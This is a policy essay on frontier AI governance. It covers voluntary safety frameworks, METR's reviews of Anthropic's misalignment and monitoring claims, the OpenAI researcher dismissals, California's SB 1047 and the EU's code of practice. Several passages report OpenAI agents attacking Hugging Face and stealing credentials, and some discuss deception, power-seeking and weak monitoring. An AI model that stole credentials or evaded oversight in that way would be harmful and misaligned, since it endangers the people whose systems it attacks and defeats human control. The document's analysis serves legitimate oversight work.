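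By early 2026, all three companies had made some of their safety promises conditional on what their competitors did. If each company may relax its safeguards when another does, one careless developer can lead all of them to weaken theirs.

Yet thresholds did sometimes stop work. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it had paused parts of the development of Astra, its next model, after internal tests showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that Astra had crossed the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. On 18 August OpenAI announced a broader slowdown while it overhauled its research and training systems, which X-Risk Daily linked to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since released Astra, but a framework that leads to even a temporary pause is much more useful than one that never affects a launch date. The Hugging Face attack had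 also embarrassed OpenAI in public, so it's hard to tell how much of the slowdown came from the framework rather than the embarrassment.

### What METR could check

Anthropic now relies on its risk reports to show that it is acting responsibly, so outsiders need some way to check them. An earlier trial, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), put the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published it with a review by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models.

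METR then reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report on whether AI could dangerously automate research, and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests and the lack of any public reports of the model automating a key field of research.

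The next report, in August, was 186 pages long and raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. It also argued that monitoring and other defences would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the remaining cases.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training for good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher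 risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The reviewers' reason for agreeing matters more than their agreement, because a model that is safe only because it isn't capable enough to do great harm stops being safe as it improves, and Anthropic is working hard to improve it. The review was also "relatively lightweight", in METR's words. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review. It did neither, and they say they changed none of their conclusions.

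In November METR published a second investigation, for which Anthropic had given it much more information. It examined, among other things, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had publicly said that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is of limited use if the developer first estimates whether a model has crossed it and outsiders are left to dispute small differences in the estimate afterwards.

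The public didn't necessarily learn more when outside assessors got better access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate worry, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could increase the danger. METR was free to state its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

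Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR is also too small for the job. METR's reviews are harsher than one would expect from a captured evaluator, but that doesn't address Gyges's further objection that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

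Researchers could at least state how much access testers had. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes weighting each hour of testing by the tester's access and independence. An hour with full access to a model's internals would count as 1, and an hour through the public interface as 0.2. If a regulator rated testers as half independent, 1,000 hours of their work on the public interface would count as 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 100 hours. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders, but even rough ones would stop a company from presenting many hours of superficial testing as thorough.

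### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later the three denied wrongdoing in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026).

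OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak understood the reason to be how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni, who co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

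Without the messages or the policies, outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may reasonably dismiss people who leak its secrets, and people who have lost their jobs may misjudge the reason. But the three also feared that the dismissals would discourage former colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety, and that could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong has reason to say less to the next evaluator. At Boeing, concerns about the 737 MAX's software never reached the FAA. An evaluator with no legal powers depends even more than the FAA on staff who are willing to speak.

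### Whether promises help or delay the law

Supporters of voluntary commitments say that the commitments give legislators rules that have already been tried. In 2023 hardly anyone could have written a good law on capability thresholds, because only a few people had tried to use them. Three years of practice have since revealed problems that a statute would need to solve, such as tests that become too easy for newer models and dangers that arise before a model is released. Lawmakers have used developers' safety frameworks, and California and New York now require large developers to publish them.

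But experience with a policy does not by itself produce a standard. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are still no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor can check whether a company did what it said, but can't check much of a claim about risk that rests on the company's private judgement. Legislators also can't learn much from evidence that Anthropic has redacted.

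The opposite argument is that voluntary promises delay legislation by making it look unnecessary. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Companies have tried to use voluntary cooperation in this way, as OpenAI did when it asked for relief from state laws in 2025. It is much less clear that the White House commitments delayed legislation. Congress had not been close to passing a law on frontier models before the first promises in July 2023, and President Biden's executive order, which imposed duties, came three months later.

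Voluntary promises also don't ensure that anyone acts on a danger once it is found. Mehta proposes a government clearinghouse that would receive reports from inside the labs and pass them to specialists who can respond. It would start as a voluntary pilot and be written into law later. Neither of the two American agencies in the plan has a mandate to demand such reports or enforce anything, so a company could stop reporting when it had something serious to report.

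Developers weakened their promises because of competition. That reason supports legislation, because a law could make Anthropic, OpenAI and Google pause together. The law would not bind developers in China, so a company could still cite competition from abroad, but it could no longer cite competition from US companies under the same law.

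## California's vetoed bill on catastrophic harm, SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers guard against catastrophic harm from their most powerful models. Wiener called it a light-touch measure, and his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* said it "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made", but most of those companies opposed it. Both houses passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, pointed out that the bill would in practice have set a national standard because Congress had passed nothing similar.

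### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. Requiring both protects small firms as training gets cheaper. In the invented example used earlier for licensing, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $6.25 million after four years, and a small firm that can afford one needs a licence. SB 1047 would not have covered that firm's model, because by then a training run would have to exceed 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations to cost more than $100 million. But the bill would also have missed cheap new models as capable as the first ones it covered. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but not the $100 million.

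The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them
- the same amount of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
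- other grave harms of comparable severity

Harm didn't count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to promptly shut down the model and every copy the developer controlled, and write a safety plan setting out its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer would also have had to publish the plan with any secrets removed. If there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, the developer could not have released the model or used it inside the company for anything except training and testing. Developers' own safety frameworks mostly neglected such internal use.

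From 2026, an outside auditor with access to unredacted documents would have checked developers' compliance every year. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

The attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent danger. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. If that computation cost $100 million, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. Those are small sums for Google, though a court could also have awarded damages. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court would have considered how good its safety plan was, whether it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared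 with those of similar developers. The comparison would have let developers set the standard for one another, because if they all weakened their plans, each would still look about as careful as the rest.

The bill would also have let courts make related companies pay if a developer had arranged its corporate structure to escape liability. This would have helped when the parent company was rich, but the group could not have covered the full loss if it exceeded the group's total assets.

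The bill would have given employees the right to warn the attorney general or the labour commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if nobody had broken a law. Existing law mostly protected people who reported illegal acts. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who supported the bill. Kokotajlo believed it would have prevented or exposed an incident in 2022, when Microsoft allegedly gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. It probably would not have, because no 2022 model is likely to have reached the bill's computing threshold. The bill also would not have helped the three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026, because it protected warnings to the state and they had allegedly shared information with a private organisation.

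### The amendments of August 2024

On 15 August Wiener accepted many changes to the bill, which Calvin explains on behalf of one of its sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", the usual test in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to adapt somebody else's model would have no duties under the bill. Developers would record their specific tests before release instead of listing them before training, when they might not yet know which tests they needed.

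Many of the changes matched requests from Anthropic. In July, Anthropic (2024) had told the committee handling the bill that it would not support the existing draft. Its staff had found many ambiguities when they first applied their own safety policy to a product, and they doubted that a new state agency would be better at deciding what made a good plan. They wanted the state to make each company publish a plan and tell the truth about it, but let the company decide what the plan contained. If a defect in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability.

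| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to an existing agency |
| End most enforcement before harm occurs | Limited fines to harm or imminent danger, but still let the attorney general seek court orders earlier |
| Make the quality of the safety plan count in court | Did so |
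| Remove the penalty of perjury | Removed it |
| Drop the rules on uniform pricing | Dropped them |
| Drop cloud companies' checks on customers | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept the limit of 72 hours |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept it |

Anthropic's plan relied on liability, which gives a company too little reason to prevent losses larger than it could pay. Anthropic wrote that honest sceptics could decline to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "though they do so at their own peril", but most of the peril would fall on other people. The stronger argument for Anthropic's approach was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and a state that required precautions too early might force the whole industry to keep using bad ones.

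In Anthropic's letter to Newsom, dated 21 August 2024, Amodei described the amended bill as halfway between the original and what the company had wanted. He thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain, and never asked Newsom outright to sign it.

### Opponents and supporters

OpenAI wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill. OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons of mass destruction are a matter of national security, which the federal government has the experts to handle, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that people had also predicted departures over California's 2018 privacy law, and that the industry had stayed.

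The case for federal rules is reasonable, and Altman had asked Congress for a federal licensing agency the year before. But the letter didn't mention licensing. It endorsed three bills in Congress that would have supported the government's AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computing and funded AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required a developer to do anything. In practice, OpenAI was asking California to wait for binding federal rules that the company was no longer proposing.

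Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that Meta objected to having to meet "standards that don't exist" and to the burden on developers who release models openly. Meta feared that developers might be held responsible for what strangers did with downloaded models. Under the bill as amended in August, a developer would have been responsible only if its model had caused or materially enabled the harm, and the shutdown duty would have excluded copies outside its control. Even so, a company releasing a powerful model openly would have taken a bigger legal risk than one that kept its model on its own servers.

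The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had money in nearly 100 AI companies, argued that the bill would hurt start-ups and help big technology companies with their "armies of lawyers". It also thought the bill unnecessary, since making a bioweapon is already a crime. (Criminal law punishes the person who makes the weapon. It doesn't require a developer to check whether its model would help.)

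The firm exaggerated how many start-ups the bill would cover. It argued that the $100 million threshold was meaningless because several start-ups had raised more than that from investors, but the threshold applied to the cost of training a single model. It also warned that three existing models exceeded 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That lower threshold applied to people adapting a model the bill already covered, whereas these three models were built from scratch.

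Critics without Andreessen Horowitz's investments shared some of its concerns. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, wrote in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) that it feared more concentration of AI in a few large companies. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li shared that fear, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* quotes her calling the proposal "troubling". Li's institute received some funding from companies such as Google and IBM. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill.

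The bill also had supporters, including Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk called it "a tough call" but thought California should probably pass the bill. In September, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta endorsed it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They said companies could feasibly test whether their models could cause severe harm. They were a small share of those companies' staff, but they knew the work, and some were publicly contradicting their own employers.

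### Whether the large developers wanted the bill

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, though they should have welcomed it if laws on extreme risk protect large developers from competition. Andreessen Horowitz never addressed this difficulty. In its letter, the firm said the bill would favour big technology companies, yet also boasted that nearly every major developer had concerns about it.

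A defender of the capture theory could reply that companies want only some extreme-risk rules. A federal licence can keep competitors out, while a state law that exposes a company to lawsuits mostly costs it money. This reply is consistent with OpenAI's conduct, but it abandons the broad claim that developers favour rules on extreme risk because such rules protect them. It leaves only the kind of capture that the experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* had feared, in which the industry gets weak rules or none.

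Anthropic's lukewarm support is harder to explain by self-interest. Anthropic had helped weaken the bill and already had a safety policy of the sort the bill required, so compliance would have been easier for it than for a rival with no policy. But OpenAI and Google had similar policies and still didn't support the bill. Musk's support is even harder to explain this way, since xAI would also have had to comply, although he may have wanted the bill to constrain his rivals.

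### Newsom's veto and the replies

Newsom took the risk seriously but objected to this bill. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said that a law for California alone might well be justified.

Newsom's main complaint was that the bill selected models by their cost and size. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how quickly they are improving. He pointed to more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

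In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener replied that Newsom was criticizing the bill for going both too far and not far enough. This reply is a little unfair, because a badly chosen threshold can do both. Wiener's stronger complaint was that the governor's office had raised none of these criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. He also argued that the veto left companies with only voluntary commitments, which nobody can enforce.

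Newsom's point about small models is correct, but it is a better argument for a wider law than for no law. He also overlooked that the bill's size threshold only decided which developers had to test their models. Whether a developer could release a model depended on the danger it posed, which is what Newsom said the law should focus on. A state can't sort models by their actual risk until somebody has tested them, so it needs a simple way to decide which ones are worth testing.

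Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* argues against regulating uses of AI instead of the models themselves. Once an unsafe general-purpose system exists, it argues, the state can ban certain uses but has no good way to enforce the bans. This is persuasive for bioweapons, since a terrorist will ignore the rules, but much less so for hospitals and banks, which regulators already inspect.

### Whether anyone can measure the risk

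In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, Todd O'Boyle of the trade group Chamber of Progress accused the legislature of acting on "science fiction fantasies". Wiener told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that people were already trying to cause the harms in the bill and that the question was whether AI would make it easier. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected more carefully in a letter published by the committee's Democrats. She liked the whistleblower protections but thought much of the bill imposed requirements "without a sound evidentiary basis".

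The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest argument of this kind that summer, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. There are roughly three ways to back up a probability. An insurer can count past accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction, and other extinctions are too different to help. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but no comparable theory predicts what people and AI systems will do. That leaves expert judgement, and nobody can check whether an expert is good at judging this, because forecasts of 1% and 0.01% will both look right for as long as humanity survives.

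Narayanan and Kapoor object that putting a number on such a guess makes it look like a measurement. Governments have to set priorities, and they don't spend money on defence against alien invasions merely because nobody can rule one out. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do some good across the whole range of risk estimates, including negligible ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against banning a technology because of a 10% chance of extinction, but much weaker against SB 1047, which never depended on such a figure. A cyberattack that causes $500 million of damage is far less severe than extinction, and it has precedents. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost companies billions of dollars without involving AI. Several of the bill's duties also pass Narayanan and Kapoor's own test, because published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers would be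 useful even if AI could never kill everyone. The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk is more vulnerable to their argument, because someone has to decide how much risk is unreasonable.

The unreliability also cuts both ways, since a refusal to regulate rests on a guess too.

### Why the experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines why estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary, from computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99% to LeCun's effectively zero. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 answered.

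Their opinions formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and thought future systems would have no goals of their own and could always be switched off. Others saw it as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. Respondents rated their agreement, from one to five, that we can always turn off AIs that misbehave, and safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. The people least worried tended to know least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire power.

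Field suggests that better knowledge of the arguments would change minds. It might, but worrying about AI could also lead people to read about its dangers. The sample is another problem, because only about a tenth of those invited took part, and safety researchers made up 9% of respondents, or about ten people. Most of them came from the fellowship where Field did the study.

Two answers that seem contradictory are more useful for legislators. While 43% of the experts agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Many experts evidently think the danger is exaggerated but still deserves work. A legislature could pass a modest law based on the same view, but it can't get a reliable probability by averaging the estimates of experts who disagree about what kind of thing AI is.

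### Doubts about power-seeking

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) criticizes the reasoning behind the higher estimates. Thorstad accepts that power helps with almost any goal, but argues that it doesn't follow that a capable agent will pursue power, let alone pursue it until humanity has permanently lost control. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, yet Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other things matter too. Anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that AI systems will care so little about everything else that they will accept the ruin of humanity to gain power.

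The usual evidence is that training often produces goals nobody intended. One simulated agent, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Thorstad replies that such examples mostly involve very simple systems and show small errors, and that language models understand human values much better. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

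The distinction between wanting some power and wanting all of it is a good one, and many warnings about AI blur it. The test of GPT-4o is poor evidence, because a model can describe the right thing to do and then not do it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 could probably have explained why stealing credentials is wrong. Still, breaking into one company is far from seizing control of the world, so the incident doesn't prove Thorstad's opponents right either.

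Thorstad's argument also doesn't apply to most of SB 1047. A person who uses a model to make a nerve agent already has the goal, so it makes no difference whether the model seeks power. Only the harm from models acting with little oversight depends partly on how the models behave on their own, and even then a model could cause $500 million in damage by mistake, without seeking power.

### The argument from irreversibility

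The main reply to all these doubts is that waiting for better evidence is safe only if there will still be time to act on it. An analysis for the California State Assembly quotes the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, on the risks of both acting early and waiting. Early measures might prove useless, but waiting for stronger evidence could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities suddenly jumped.

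An example with invented numbers shows why the legislature may not need a precise probability that the danger is real. Suppose a safety law costs $200 million a year, and in five years everybody will know whether the danger is real. If it is, there is a 10% chance of a $1 trillion disaster before then, and the law would halve that chance. Passing the law now costs $1 billion over the five years. Waiting adds an expected loss equal to the probability that the danger is real times $50 billion (0.1 × 0.5 × $1 trillion). Acting early is therefore better if that probability is above 2%, so the legislature doesn't have to decide whether it is 5% or 50%.

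It does have to believe that the figure is above 2%, and the sceptics have two good replies. First, a large enough imagined loss can justify precautions against nearly anything, including the alien invasion, so there has to be some positive reason to take a danger seriously, such as tests showing that models can already do part of the harmful work. Second, laws can be hard to reverse. An agency may remain after the fear that led to it has passed, and if a developer decides not to release an open model, the research that would have used it can't be recovered later. The argument works best for rules that impose little burden and are easy to repeal.

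### The California report of June 2025

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Li, who had opposed the bill, co-led the group with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

They argued that policymakers needn't wait for harm to happen, because they can also learn from experiments, simulations and the history of other industries. For example, nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. They also cited tobacco companies, which knew far more about the dangers of their product than they told the public. They did not try to settle how likely an AI catastrophe is, and they weren't sure that the most alarming predictions were right, but they wrote that if those predictions were right, doing nothing would have extremely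 serious consequences.

The group mostly recommended ways of getting more evidence: published safety practices, outside assessment, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. It thought the amount of computation was useful for choosing which models to cover but preferred to combine it with other measures. Anthropic summed up the group's approach as "trust but verify" when it endorsed SB 53, the narrower bill that Wiener wrote next.

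This is a good answer to Lofgren's objection. A lack of evidence is a strong reason to make developers look for it and share what they find, even though it is a poor reason to block a model. On that view, the most defensible parts of SB 1047 were its tests, audits and incident reports, and Newsom's veto stopped the state from collecting the kind of evidence he wanted.

Events in 2026 have made the narrower harms the bill covered more credible. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have been a reportable incident under SB 1047, and the advances in cybersecurity that led OpenAI to pause parts of Astra's development make attacks on critical infrastructure more plausible. Neither these events nor METR's reviews of Anthropic provide a probability of extinction. METR could review only what the company agreed to show it, whereas an auditor under SB 1047 would have had a legal right to see the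 unredacted documents.

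## How developers helped write the European Union's AI code and standards

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the European Union already had a binding law on frontier models. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act leaves most of the details to a code of practice for general-purpose models and to technical standards for other AI systems, and developers helped write both.

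### Lobbying on the Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal banned a few uses of AI, set strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and left most AI alone. General-purpose models didn't fit this scheme well, because the same model can write a poem or sort job applications. A developer would have to meet the strict rules if the law treated the model itself as high-risk, but most of the work would fall on the developer's customers if the law classified only uses.

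OpenAI wanted the EU to regulate AI according to how it is used. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) published a seven-page paper that the company had sent to EU officials in September 2022. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. It opposed an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work, and suggested labelling AI-generated content instead. It also wanted exemptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting a job description.

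OpenAI got nearly all of this, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so its paper may have made little difference. The paper was written eight months before Altman called for licensing, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI was asking for regulation in Washington while fighting it in Brussels. Altman's remarks are better evidence. He told reporters in London, the same month he testified to the Senate, that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the threat.

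After ChatGPT's success, the European Parliament proposed separate duties for "foundation models", and lobbying increased. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations (*Byte by byte*, 2023). Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles.

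European start-ups then joined the lobbying. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the start-up Mistral, said the rules would in effect prohibit European language models, and he helped organise a protest letter from 150 companies. France had hopes for Mistral, as Germany did for Aleph Alpha, which had recently raised $500 million. By November 2023 France, Germany and Italy were reportedly opposing any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the issue.

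| Request | Who made it | What the final Act did |
|---|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Agreed |
| Label AI-generated content instead of calling the system high-risk | OpenAI | Agreed |
| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education | OpenAI | Largely agreed |
| Exempt models that are not on the market | Microsoft | Exempted models used for research and development before release |
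| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | Required no outside audit, but let the regulator appoint experts |
| Have no special tier for the most capable models | Google | Refused |
| Leave foundation models unregulated | France, Germany, Italy | Refused |

The companies narrowed the Act considerably, but the campaign for a complete exemption failed. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. The heaviest duties apply to those models.

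### Who wrote the code

The Commission's new AI Office put independent experts in charge of drafting the code. Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that there were 13 experts and about 1,000 participants. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, was one of three chairs for the safety and security chapter. Markus Anderljung, a lead author of the 2023 paper on licensing frontier models, was a vice-chair.

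Other participants heavily outnumbered developers, as Google complained to the Commission, but developers had much better access. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl, developers could attend special workshops with the chairs. American companies made up nearly half of those invited. Everyone else attended crowded online meetings, where they submitted questions beforehand, voted on which ones the chairs should answer, and could react to speakers only with emojis. Campaign groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant recalled organisers telling them then that only minor changes were still possible.

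The chairs had a good reason to consult developers separately, since few other people knew which tests were feasible. But sources told the two groups that the organisers never circulated the promised minutes, so anyone who thought a developer had exaggerated a test's difficulty had no chance to reply.

The Commission also hired three outside organisations with ties to the industry to support the drafting. Wavestone, a consultancy, had won a Microsoft partnership award. The second, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which works with several developers. The third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, took membership fees from Google, Meta and Microsoft, among others. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaigners took the matter to the EU's ombudsman.

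### What the safety chapter requires

The code came out on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and it turns much of developers' own safety frameworks into a common procedure. Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, describe the last as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and list deception, self-replication and power-seeking among its possible causes.

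For each of these risks, the developer sets measurable levels of danger, including at least one that its model has not reached, and estimates when a future model will exceed the highest level reached so far. It then tests the model and adds a safety margin for anything the tests might have missed. If the remaining risk isn't acceptable, the developer must stop developing, selling or using the model, even internally, until it has reduced the risk. The developer decides what counts as acceptable but has to justify the decision to the AI Office.

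The code gives outsiders more power than they had in METR's reviews of Anthropic:

- The AI Office receives the developer's framework and its report on each model without redactions, except any that national security law requires.
- Independent evaluators normally take part in testing before release. A developer that doesn't use any has to explain why.
- After release, evaluators get free access to the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. The developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days.
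- Developers report serious incidents within two days if a model disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death.

Developers also promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's examples include not retaliating against staff who give the authorities information about systemic risks, but the code does not make this a separate duty. Even a firm duty might not have helped the researchers OpenAI dismissed, for the same reason that SB 1047's protections might not have.

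The code repeatedly requires "state-of-the-art" methods, and it defines the state of the art as research that goes beyond best practice. A regulator whose staff knew the research well enough could use that definition to require more than any company currently does. If the code required only best practice, AI developers could lower the standard together, because the code defines best practice as whatever they accept as best.

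### What changed between drafts

The second draft, from December 2024, listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers had to assess. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical words, for this assessment to become optional, according to lobbying papers that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) made it optional. The third draft also replaced a duty to check the copyright status of other people's datasets with one to make "reasonable efforts" to get information about them. It dropped the performance indicators that had accompanied each commitment, and the chairs said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead.

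ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, expressed "grave concern" that the drafts were weakening it. The final code partly addressed their concern. It requires developers to consider discrimination, privacy, the environment and the concentration of power, among others, when they list the risks their model might pose. If they find that one of these risks is systemic, they have to assess it and keep it at an acceptable level, as they do for the four compulsory risks. The final code therefore gives more protection against discrimination than the third draft did, but less than the second.

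Corporate Europe Observatory documented the separate workshops, the matching requests and the change that followed. It inferred that Google and Microsoft had coordinated, though both might have copied the wording from a trade association. It also inferred that their lobbying caused the change, which is quite likely, but the US government was pressing the Commission too. There was also a respectable legal argument for the change, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, and much weaker models can also discriminate. Insiders said that the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments, which gave them some influence, but the investigation did not trace any change in the text to them. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom Corporate Europe Observatory consulted, said such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict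 of interest.

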